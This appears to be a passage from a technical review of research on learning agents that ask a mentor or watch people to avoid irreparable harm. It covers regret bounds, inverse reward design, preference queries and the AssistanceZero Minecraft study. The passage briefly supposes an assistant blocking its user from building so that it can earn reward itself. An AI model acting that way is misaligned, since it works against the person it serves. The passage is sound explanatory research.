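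Whether observation is harmful often depends on the preferences the agent is trying to learn. Suppose that recording the owner's conversations for a week would improve the assistant's later decisions by 0.5. The assistant is 95% sure that she wouldn't mind, but if she does, recording her causes a harm of 20. The expected value is 0.5 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.5, so it shouldn't record her without asking. If it asks first and she answers reliably, it records only if she doesn't mind, and the expected value is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48.

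Asking permission doesn't always work, because people who know they are being recorded may behave differently. The assistant may then have to choose between good evidence and consent. Asking for permission is also an observation that nobody has approved. The assistant therefore has to start with an observation that its designers judged harmless in advance, and that judgement can be wrong, just as a prior or a model of the human can be.

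An experiment on a whole society is harder to limit. A trial in one town can show how residents respond to a guaranteed income, but not what happens to wages and prices when everybody in the country has one. The smallest trial that answers the question may be the entire change, so there is no equivalent of cutting a hatch in the wall. A nationwide change also leaves no unaffected group for comparison. People who grow up under the new arrangement will judge it partly by preferences it gave them, so even unanimous approval wouldn't show that their parents would have chosen it. Repealing the law may not restore the society that existed before, and if that society can't be restored, the experiment has the payoffs in the last row of the wall table. An agent that is 60% sure of what people want would value the experiment at 1.2, but if the true figure is 20%, the experiment's value is −7.6.

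## Can asking a mentor make learning safe when mistakes are irreparable?

When trying an action might do irreparable harm, an agent can instead ask a *mentor*, somebody who already knows what to do. The mentor chooses the action herself, whereas in the off-switch game the machine proposes a plan and the human can veto it. Having the mentor choose is safer in one respect, because she may not recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, but she would be very unlikely to carry it out herself (Cohen and Hutter, 2020, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*).

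An agent that asked about every action would be as safe as its mentor, but it would save her no work. To be useful, an agent has to ask less and less often while staying safe.

### A chance of catastrophe in every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that faces T situations, one per round. For example, the agent could be a program that looks at a spot on each patient's X-ray and either orders a biopsy or sends the patient home. In each round it can choose for itself or ask an experienced doctor, who then makes the choice. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a death from a cancer the program missed. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in a round if the agent takes action y in situation x, given that no catastrophe has happened yet.

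The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs. Its regret is how far this product falls short of the mentor's:

regret = Π_t μ(x_t, m(x_t)) − Π_t μ(x_t, y_t)

Here m(x) is the action the mentor would choose in situation x, and each product runs over all T rounds.

Most research on learning agents adds up the payoffs instead, and requires only that the average loss per round approach zero. That requirement is too weak when a single failure is final. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 per round, the chance of getting through a million rounds without a catastrophe is about 0.005%. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for total regret that approaches zero as T grows. A longer job can be safer overall because the agent knows T in advance and can ask more questions in total, while still asking in a smaller share of rounds.

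The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the payoffs, and one guarantee covers every payoff function that meets the assumptions. The designers don't have to define what counts as a catastrophe.

### Advice about similar situations

If no situation ever repeats exactly, the agent can save questions only by applying old answers to new cases. Plaut and colleagues make an assumption that they call *local generalization*. There is a number L such that, for all situations x and x′,

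|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

The left side compares the action the mentor would choose in situation x with the one she would choose in x′, when both are taken in x. The inequality means that advice about one situation is almost as good in a similar one, and becomes less reliable as the situations grow further apart. Suppose the distance between two spots is the difference in their sizes in millimetres, and L is 0.01. Applying the doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot to a 3.1 mm spot then changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001.

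The assumption could fail if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues reply that size alone would then describe a spot poorly, and that a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to have this description or know L, but it does need to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones. Much of the difficulty then lies in this measurement, because an agent that measures distance badly will follow advice that doesn't apply.

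Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice meant certain catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that it can't do this without constantly asking the mentor, even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn.

### Why asking less often can be fatal

Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of asking falls to zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

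In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the agent can't use the safe action in one section to work out the safe action in the next. It has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked the mentor, and about half of its guesses are wrong.

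The agent is most at risk when the number of sections is intermediate. If there are only a few, it can ask about all of them. If there are as many sections as rounds, each is so narrow that the wrong action does little harm, and even an agent that never asked would have an 88% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Between these extremes, there are too many sections to ask about and the errors still add up. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds with about 31,600 sections, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%. If it asks 10,000 questions in 100 million rounds with a million sections, its chance is about 4 in a million. These figures are all calculated from the construction for L = 1.

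This case is very unfavourable because the safe action changes at random across thousands of sections. A doctor's policy for ordering biopsies is probably much simpler, and an agent that knows the policy is simple can learn it from fewer questions.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows and can learn. There are two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn.

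The *VC dimension* is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, the rules that order a biopsy for every spot above some size have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule orders a biopsy for the smaller of two spots but not for the larger.

The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner by choosing each situation in response to its earlier guesses. It is infinite for the size rules if sizes can take any value, because the adversary can always choose a size for which the earlier answers don't settle what to do.

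Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero if either of these conditions holds:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension.
- The class has a finite VC dimension and the situations are *smooth*, which means that no set of situations is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

Smoothness prevents the adversary from mostly choosing the few sizes that remain unsettled. Ordinary learners, for whom no mistake is catastrophic, succeed under the same conditions. So an agent that can learn a class of policies when there is no risk of catastrophe can also learn it despite that risk, provided it can ask for help and advice carries over from one case to another.

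The algorithm for two actions combines a standard learner with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. The agent keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight. In some rounds, picked at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have chosen differently.
2. In the other rounds, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with larger weights, and notes which action that policy recommends.
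3. Before acting, it searches its record for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the same action.
4. If that situation is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor chooses, and adds the case to its record.

The search in step 3 covers only cases with the same action, because a similar patient whom the doctor sent home is no evidence that a biopsy is safe.

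The learner limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check limits the harm from each one. Suppose there is one feature, such as size, and a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds allow about 100 mistakes, each of which lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.0001, for a total regret of 0.01. The bound on questions is 100,000, or one every ten rounds.

### Actions with permanent effects

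The regret measure used so far compares the agent with the mentor in the same situations, even if the mentor would have ended up in better ones. A useful agent must also do more than avoid disaster. Plaut and colleagues therefore extend the result to an agent that collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, in an environment where its actions affect what it faces next and some can't be undone. Such environments include the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which no agent can solve by trial and error. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn if she started in the same place and chose every action herself.

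Their proof is a chain of three *reductions*, each of which uses a solution to one problem to solve a harder one:

- **From constant to occasional feedback.** They start with a learner that sees the correct action after every round. The new agent asks at random in about *k* of the T rounds, and the learner sees only those. The bound on its mistakes is T/*k* times the bound for *k* rounds with full feedback.
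- **From few mistakes to no catastrophe.** They add the check for unfamiliar situations, which limits the harm from each remaining mistake.
- **From no catastrophe to high reward.** They prove that the same agent, without any changes, loses at most T + 1 times as much reward as its regret in the catastrophe problem, with that regret measured as a sum.

The last step is surprising because an agent can often avoid disaster by doing nothing, which earns no reward. But this agent's guarantee holds for every suitable payoff function, including functions that measure how likely an action is to lead to the same situations as the mentor's action. The agent therefore tends to end up in situations much like the mentor's. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues split the lost reward into reward lost by reaching worse situations and reward lost by choosing worse actions once there.

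The bounds on the lost reward and on the number of questions both grow in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. (This ignores constants and logarithms.) The exponent is below 1, so the average loss per step approaches zero, but it does so very slowly when n is large. With 10 features and a million steps, the exponent is 21/22 and the bound is about 534,000. The agent could then lose about half of all the reward available and ask in about half of all steps without violating the guarantee. The table gives the bound as a share of all steps.

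| Features | A million steps | A billion steps | A trillion steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% | 87% |

With 10 features, it would take 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the bound down to 1%.

These are upper limits, and an agent could do much better in practice. The limits are so weak because a mentor has to answer an enormous number of questions to cover a space with many dimensions. Irreversibility doesn't seem to be the cause, since Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm for environments where every error is recoverable has the same exponent. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples at the start, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. They also say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, and it relies on perfect measurements of distance. This is like having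 a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

### Bayesian agents that ask

Other agents decide when to ask by using Bayes' rule to work out which actions are safe. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward in each state. The mentor must never take an action that permanently reduces the reward the agent can get, and in every state she must have some chance of taking an action that is best in the long run.

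The agent regularly draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it still considers, the mentor might take that action. If so, the action is safe, as long as the true hypothesis is still among them. If not, the agent lets the mentor choose. It also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so it takes small risks instead of asking forever about remote possibilities.

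Each time the mentor chooses, the agent learns something about which hypothesis is true, so it doesn't need to ask very often. For an agent that looks about a million steps ahead, Kosoy bounds regret at about 3% of the possible reward and the number of questions at about 32, ignoring constant factors. But these factors are large. One is N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses it is about 32, which raises the regret bound to about 100% of the possible reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

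Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the agent can learn to do better than its mentor. For example, if every action is safe, even a mentor who picks at random meets the conditions, and the agent can still learn which action is best.

Cohen and Hutter allow an infinite list of hypotheses, which can include every world that a computer could simulate. The agent takes the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%. A new policy would earn rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under them, while a familiar policy would earn 0.5 under all three. If β is 0.95, the agent considers only the first two hypotheses. The new policy has a worst case of 0.8 under those two, so the agent adopts it. If β is 0.98, the agent considers all three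 and keeps to the familiar policy.

Such an agent has little reason to explore, so it relies on the mentor to show it what works. It is more likely to ask when it thinks the mentor might earn much more reward than it would earn itself in the worst case, and it always asks when that worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking approaches zero.

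They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent probably never causes an event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers don't need to describe the event, although a computer must be able to check for it within certain limits. The proof relies on a hypothesis that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can count against this hypothesis before the event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it and assigns a worst-case reward of zero to any action that would cause the event.

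The guarantee holds with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the prior probability of the true hypothesis, and *c* is how probable the zero-reward version is relative to the true one. If *w* is one in a million and *c* is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within 10⁻¹¹ of 1. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can help a great deal. If this raised *w* to one half, β would only have to be within 0.000005 of 1.

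An agent this pessimistic also avoids unprecedented events that people would welcome, because it doesn't distinguish them from disasters. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The table compares the agents.

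| Agent | What it assumes about the world | What it assumes about the mentor | What the proof guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plaut and colleagues | Advice carries over to similar situations | Her policy belongs to a known, learnable class | Nearly the mentor's reward, with a bound for any number of steps |
| Kosoy | One of finitely many hypotheses is true | She is always safe and sometimes takes the best action | Nearly the best possible reward, with a bound for far-sighted agents |
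| Cohen and Hutter | The true hypothesis is on a possibly infinite list | Her policy is on a possibly infinite list | At least the mentor's reward eventually, and probably no unprecedented events |

Cohen and Hutter don't say how long their agent takes to reach the mentor's level, and computing its choices exactly is infeasible in general. Kosoy's agent is easier to compute but needs a short list of hypotheses about the world that includes the true one. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs no such hypotheses, but it has to measure how similar situations are.

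### What the mentor has to provide

An agent like the one Plaut and colleagues describe can match its mentor without learning a utility function. It copies her choices without interpreting them, so it needs no model of the human and can't draw the wrong conclusion about what she wants. But it also copies her mistakes. If she orders a dish out of habit, the agent will order it too, even if she would have preferred something else.

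The agent decides whether to ask based on how unfamiliar a case is, not how valuable an answer would be. It may ask which colour of paper to use for a parcel unlike any it has seen, even if nobody cares about the colour. It may also fail to ask about a familiar-looking case where an error would be very harmful, unless its measure of distance separates that case from the familiar ones.

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so she has to be extremely reliable. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds without one, and an agent with zero regret would do no better. For a 99% chance, her risk per round would have to be about one in 100 million. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

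The mentor must also be available. In all three models, she can act as soon as the agent asks, which is unrealistic if the agent works much faster than people do. Even with a single feature, the bound for a million rounds allowed 100,000 questions, which is a lot for one doctor to answer.

Finally, the mentor has to know what to do when the agent asks for help. The agent asks when a situation is unlike those it has seen before, and such situations may be new to the mentor too. If the agent can do things that no person has ever done, nobody may know which of them are safe. Plaut and colleagues would like to study cautious learning without a mentor, for instance from bad but not catastrophic experiences, as when someone becomes more careful about food after food poisoning. Their present model doesn't include this kind of learning.

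## What have experiments with agents that ask or watch people found?

Most of the results so far are theorems or calculations about small examples. Since 2017, researchers have also built agents that learn what people want from stated goals, answers and corrections. They have tested most of these agents with simulated people and a few with real people.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function usually has certain situations in mind, and the function may be wrong in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a robot that treats the function she writes as evidence about the one she really has. The robot assumes that she tends to write functions that work well in the environment she was thinking of:

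P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

Here V is the average true reward the robot would earn in that environment by following the stated reward, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. This is the noisily rational model again, applied to writing a reward function.

In their example, the designer wants a robot to cross open ground to a target, preferably on dirt rather than grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her training environment has none, so a penalty for it wouldn't have changed the robot's behaviour there. Her stated reward is therefore equally good evidence for a true reward that penalises lava and for one that doesn't, and the robot's beliefs about lava remain the same as its prior.

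Suppose the robot now meets lava. Taking a shortcut across it would earn 5 if lava made no difference, and going around it earns 3. The robot thinks that crossing the lava could add 10, add nothing or subtract 10, each with probability 1/3.

| What crossing the lava adds | Shortcut | Way round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| −10 | −5 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |
| Worst case | −5 | 3 |

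A robot that maximizes average reward across the reward functions it considers possible drives across the lava, however uncertain it is. To make the uncertainty affect the robot's route, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it plan for the worst case among reward functions sampled from its posterior. The caution in their experiments therefore comes from both the robot's beliefs and this planning rule.

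The experiments compared the cautious robot with one that took the stated reward literally, counting how often each robot's route touched lava on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava as a separate kind of terrain. In another, two sensors gave matching readings in training but different readings for lava, which one classed as grass and the other as the target. The literal robot might drive to a lava cell, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors identified.

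In two harder versions, the robot received 50 measurements of each cell instead of the name of the terrain. The cautious robot did about as well as in the simple versions when the designer's reward was a formula applied directly to these measurements. All the robots did worse when her reward depended on a program that classified each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the program was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target.

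Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the unknown terrain were gold worth 10, it would still go around and miss a gain of 12. A robot that could ask what the terrain was worth before choosing would average (15 + 5 + 3)/3, or about 7.7, which is better than either row at the bottom of the table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, but their robot asks none. They tested it with a simulated designer and a single simple model of her mistakes, which didn't include systematic errors. They warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the robot's prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

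### Asking the designer to compare rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added questions to inverse reward design. In its example, an assistant books flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the assistant's reward function until it picks the best flight on her screen, a $7 nonstop. She doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant books one next time.

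Her finished reward function shows only which flight she likes best. To learn more, the assistant offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but she picks the second function, so the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

An assistant can learn a lot from comparisons between bad options. If a perfectly rational designer picks the best of four reward functions, there are four possible results, but if she compares them in pairs, the assistant can learn the complete ranking, which has 24 possible results.

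The assistant chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is

(uncertainty about her answer) − (uncertainty that would remain about her answer if the assistant knew her true reward)

The second term excludes questions that she would answer at random. For example, if she has no preference between two options and tosses a coin to choose, her answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, the maximum for two options. An assistant that knew her reward would be just as uncertain about her answer, so the gain is 0.

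Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choosing among 100 flights, each described by 20 features, and on navigating a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. The assistant asked 20 questions about one training environment and then acted in 100 new ones. In most of the tests it started with a million candidate reward functions. Singling out one takes about 20 bits of information, and a choice between two options gives at most 1 bit, so 20 such questions would barely be enough even with perfect answers. A choice among five options gives at most 2.3 bits.

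The experiments compared asking small questions with having a simulated designer repeatedly pick from the complete list of reward functions, as in the original method. Her first pick from the complete list was more informative than an answer to a small question. But after as few as five questions, the assistant that asked small questions did better in new environments, because it had begun to learn how she ranked the inferior options. Choosing questions by information gain also worked much better than choosing them at random, especially later, when a random question was unlikely to address what the assistant still didn't know.

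In these tests the simulated designer made mistakes at exactly the rate the assistant expected. Mindermann and colleagues also assumed that she would be as reliable with a long list of options as with a short one, an assumption they call unrealistic. To make questions easier, they designed another type of question in which she adjusts the weight of one or a few features while the others stay fixed.

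One test did use a wrong model. The true reward depended on combinations of features, but the assistant considered only rewards that scored each feature separately and added the scores. It became confident and still performed badly in new environments. When it considered the right kind of reward, the same simple questions were enough for it to do well. The assistant that watched a user order lunch was also falsely confident, but because of an error in its model of the human rather than in its list of candidate rewards.

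The questions don't solve the problem of lava. If a feature never appears in the training environment, every question about that environment has an expected information gain of 0 about the feature's value, so the assistant can't learn that value by asking. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new environments to ask about. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2023 follow-up, instead combines the questions with risk-averse planning.

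### Asking which behaviour is better

People often can't judge a reward function directly, and they may not be able to demonstrate what they want either. For example, it is hard to move a robot arm with many joints by hand, or to show a car how to perform an aggressive manoeuvre. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) therefore had a robot show a person two ways of behaving and ask which she preferred.

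The robot keeps a probability distribution over a continuous range of reward functions. It asks a person to choose between two behaviours, and each answer rules out, or makes less likely, the reward functions that disagree with it. The robot constructs the pair whose answer should narrow the distribution the most. Both behaviours must be physically possible, so it can't ask about a car that turns on the spot. In simulated driving, the robot approached the desired reward function faster than versions that chose questions without considering what they would learn, or that didn't construct new behaviours to ask about. Sadigh and colleagues then tried the method with real users.

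*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that a robot trying only to reduce its own uncertainty may ask questions that people find very hard to answer. For instance, it may ask a user to compare two driving styles that differ so slightly that the user can only guess. The paper proposes weighing how much the robot would learn from a correct answer against how confidently the person could give one. Easier questions help the robot as well as the user, because people answer them wrongly less often.

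*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes a robot that learns by asking people to compare behaviours and to answer questions about particular features. In simulations, the robot learned faster from both kinds of question than from comparisons alone. In a laboratory study of driving style, participants preferred the robot that had learned from both. The laboratory study is a useful test because participants judged the resulting behaviour themselves, whereas a simulated user answers according to the researchers' model of people.

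### Asking for help after getting stuck

The agents above ask what somebody wants, but the agent in *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) already has the right reward function and doesn't know which situations it can't escape. For example, a robot arm may push an object off a table and be unable to reach it. A person then has to put the object back, and normally has to keep watching the robot to notice when this happens.

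Their agent learns to predict whether it can still recover, and asks for a reset when it puts the chance below one half. The person who resets it also says which of its recent positions were recoverable. This takes few answers, because once the agent is stuck it stays stuck. The person can check the middle of the record, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. In a record of 25,000 steps, about 15 answers are enough to find when the agent got stuck. The agent then treats every action that leads to a stuck position as worse than anything else it could do.

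The table gives the average number of labels the agent needed in each simulated task. Two tasks also included a comparison with agents that need a label at every step.

| Task | How the agent gets stuck | Labels it needed | Labels with one at every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing a maze | Falls into a trench | 3,260 | 200,000 |
| Moving a mug | Drops it outside a boundary | 1,021 | No such comparison |
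| Inserting a peg | Drops it off the table | 2,083 | No such comparison |
| Running at a set speed | Flips onto its back | 8,748 | 3 million |

The agent asked for 80 resets while learning to move the mug and 124 while learning to insert the peg. Across tasks like these, it needed about 100 resets in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. It asked less often as training went on.

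In the maze, the agent came to treat almost every place off the route to the goal as inescapable, even places it could have left. This did no harm because the agent had no reason to go to those places. But in a task with several good routes, the same mistake could make the agent give up useful options.

The agent also doesn't consider the stakes when deciding whether to ask. It waits until it is probably stuck, even if a reset takes little effort and staying stuck wastes a lot.

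The more important limitation is that the agent learns about traps by falling into them. In the maze, it even learned faster when it moved at random after it believed it was stuck, because it saw more of the trench. Learning this way is sensible only if somebody can get the agent out. The mentors in the previous section choose an action before any damage occurs, but here the person repairs the damage afterwards. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when no one can repair it.

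### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied one in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant tries to help. This game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

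Both players gain 1 point for each action that moves the building one step closer to the plan and lose 1 point for each that moves it one step further away. The assistant learns by watching what the person builds and from corrections. It can't ask questions in words. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, saw the person break one of the extra blocks, and removed the others itself.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. Even after adjustments, it built only 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

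AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, revising its estimate of the goal based on the person's simulated actions. With the same simulated builder, it built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

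#### Which model of people works best?

The assistant trains with a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of simulating one. Some were based on the assumption that people choose good actions for reaching their goal, others imitated recordings of five people building houses, and a third kind combined imitation with planning. The table compares four of them with real people building alone. The prediction error is the average penalty for failing to predict what the people did next, so lower is better.

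| Model of the builder | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisily rational | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Plans to maximise reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitates recordings and plans | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The first two models build far too fast and predict people badly. When the researchers tested every assistant with every model, the assistants trained with these two did worst, and those trained with models combining imitation and planning did best. This is direct evidence that the human model matters, and that noisy rationality can be a poor choice even when the goal is as clear as a house plan. However, the comparison used only simulated builders, so it doesn't show how much each wrong model would have harmed a real person.

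#### Comparison with imitation

The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that resemble current language models. The first learned to predict a builder's next action and acted when it was confident, as a coding assistant completes a programmer's line. The second received further training to imitate an expert human helper, which corresponds to *supervised fine-tuning*, a standard stage in training chatbots.

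| Assistant | House finished | Actions by the simulated builder | Share of the house built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the builder about a quarter of the work. The difference in how much of the house was finished is within the margin of error. The comparison also favours AssistanceZero, because it had trained with the same simulated builder that the researchers used for the test, and the imitating assistant had learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help.

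A study with 16 real participants avoids the first problem. Each person built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The sample is small, but the participants hadn't supplied the assistant's training data, and the houses were new to it.

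### Do language models have a reason to ask?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages chatbots from asking clarifying questions, because raters usually judge one reply at a time. Suppose a chatbot is 60% sure which of two programs a user wants. Raters give the right program 1, the wrong one 0, and a question 0.5 because it leaves the task unfinished. Guessing scores 0.6 on average, so training favours it. If raters instead judged the whole conversation and gave 0.9 to a question followed by the right program, training would favour asking.

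The example also shows that the result depends on the raters. If they rated a good question 0.7, the chatbot would learn to ask even from ratings of single replies. Laidlaw and colleagues offer the argument as a reason to look for alternatives and don't test it. Their experiment has no assistant trained on ratings because, they explain, a single action in Minecraft, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge, and more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements.

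One proposal is to turn a conversation into an assistance game. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. In programming, the hidden task could be to write code that passes a set of tests. The assistant would then have a reason to ask about the task and to fix bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

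This would give a language model much the same incentive as the agents in the theory. But the simulated user would be another model of a human, and the Minecraft results show that the choice of human model can matter a lot. The judge would also work from a written description of the task, which may omit something the user cares about, as the designer's reward omitted lava.

### How closely do the tests match the theory?

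Only some of the systems represent uncertainty about what people want, and few of the tests included the errors that matter most for safety.

| Experiment | Probabilities over reward functions | Wrong model of people or their goals | Loss that nobody could repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Yes, from samples | Stated reward omits lava, but no deliberately wrong model of the designer | Lava stands for one |
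| Mindermann and colleagues | Yes, over a list of candidates | One test with the wrong kind of reward | No |
| Sadigh and colleagues | Yes, over a continuous range | Real users, who may not fit the model | No |
| Xie and colleagues | No, only a prediction of whether the agent is stuck | No, the labels are correct | No, a person resets the agent |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Approximately, for each block | Several simulated models, then real people | No, players can remove blocks |

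AssistanceZero is the closest to a large-scale assistance game, but its beliefs are a neural network's predictions rather than the result of applying Bayes' rule to a stated prior. The network learned from a collection of houses, so its predictions may be unreliable for a building unlike them. It also predicts each position separately, so it gives the chance of brick at each point in a wall but not directly the chance that the entire wall is brick.

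The assistant's mistakes also do little harm. A wrong block loses 1 point, and removing it gains the point back, so the assistant should place any block that is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong block permanently lost 100 points, the assistant would have to be more than 99% sure. Suppose it is 99.5% sure of each block but right only 90% of the time. Under the experiment's rules, it gains an average of 0.8 points per block and looks like a good assistant. With the permanent loss, it would still place the blocks but lose an average of 9.1 points on each.

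## When does observing first beat acting at once or not acting at all?

An agent that might do irreparable harm can act at once, find out more first, or leave things as they are. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) cites a classic expected-utility analysis of a similar choice between automated execution, dialogue and inaction. The calculation below adds the errors and dangers from the earlier sections. It doesn't come from a paper, and its figures are invented to show how the parts combine.

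### Acting, observing and refraining

Suppose an action would bring the user a benefit B or, with probability *p*, a loss L. The agent can observe first, for instance by asking her, and then act only if the evidence favours it. Observing has four drawbacks:

- It subtracts *c* from the outcome, for time and effort.
- It causes the loss L itself with probability *q*.
- It wrongly approves a harmful action at rate *a*.
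- It wrongly rejects a good action at rate *b*.

The three choices are then worth

acting = (1 − *p*)B − *p*L

observing = (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)B − *pa*L − *c* − *q*L

refraining = 0

Observing beats acting when the harm it prevents is greater than the benefits it blocks plus its own cost and danger:

*p*(1 − *a*)L > (1 − *p*)*b*B + *c* + *q*L

Observing beats refraining when the benefits that still get through are greater than the harm that gets through plus the same cost and danger:

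(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)B > *pa*L + *c* + *q*L

Let B = 1, L = 1,000, *p* = 1%, *a* = 1%, *b* = 5%, *c* = 0.02 and *q* = 0. Acting at once is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and observing first is worth 0.9405 − 0.1 − 0.02, or about 0.82. In the table, one figure changes at a time.

| What changes | Acting | Observing | Refraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −9.01 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Observing wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions | −9.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
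| Observing causes the loss one time in 1,000 | −9.01 | −0.18 | 0 |
| The loss is 10,000 | −99.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| The loss is only 2 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0 |

In the first row, observing is far better than acting but only slightly better than refraining. Observing becomes worse than refraining once *a* exceeds about 9.2%. A much smaller *q* is enough to do the same, because the agent runs that risk every time it observes, while *a* matters only in the 1% of cases where the action is harmful.

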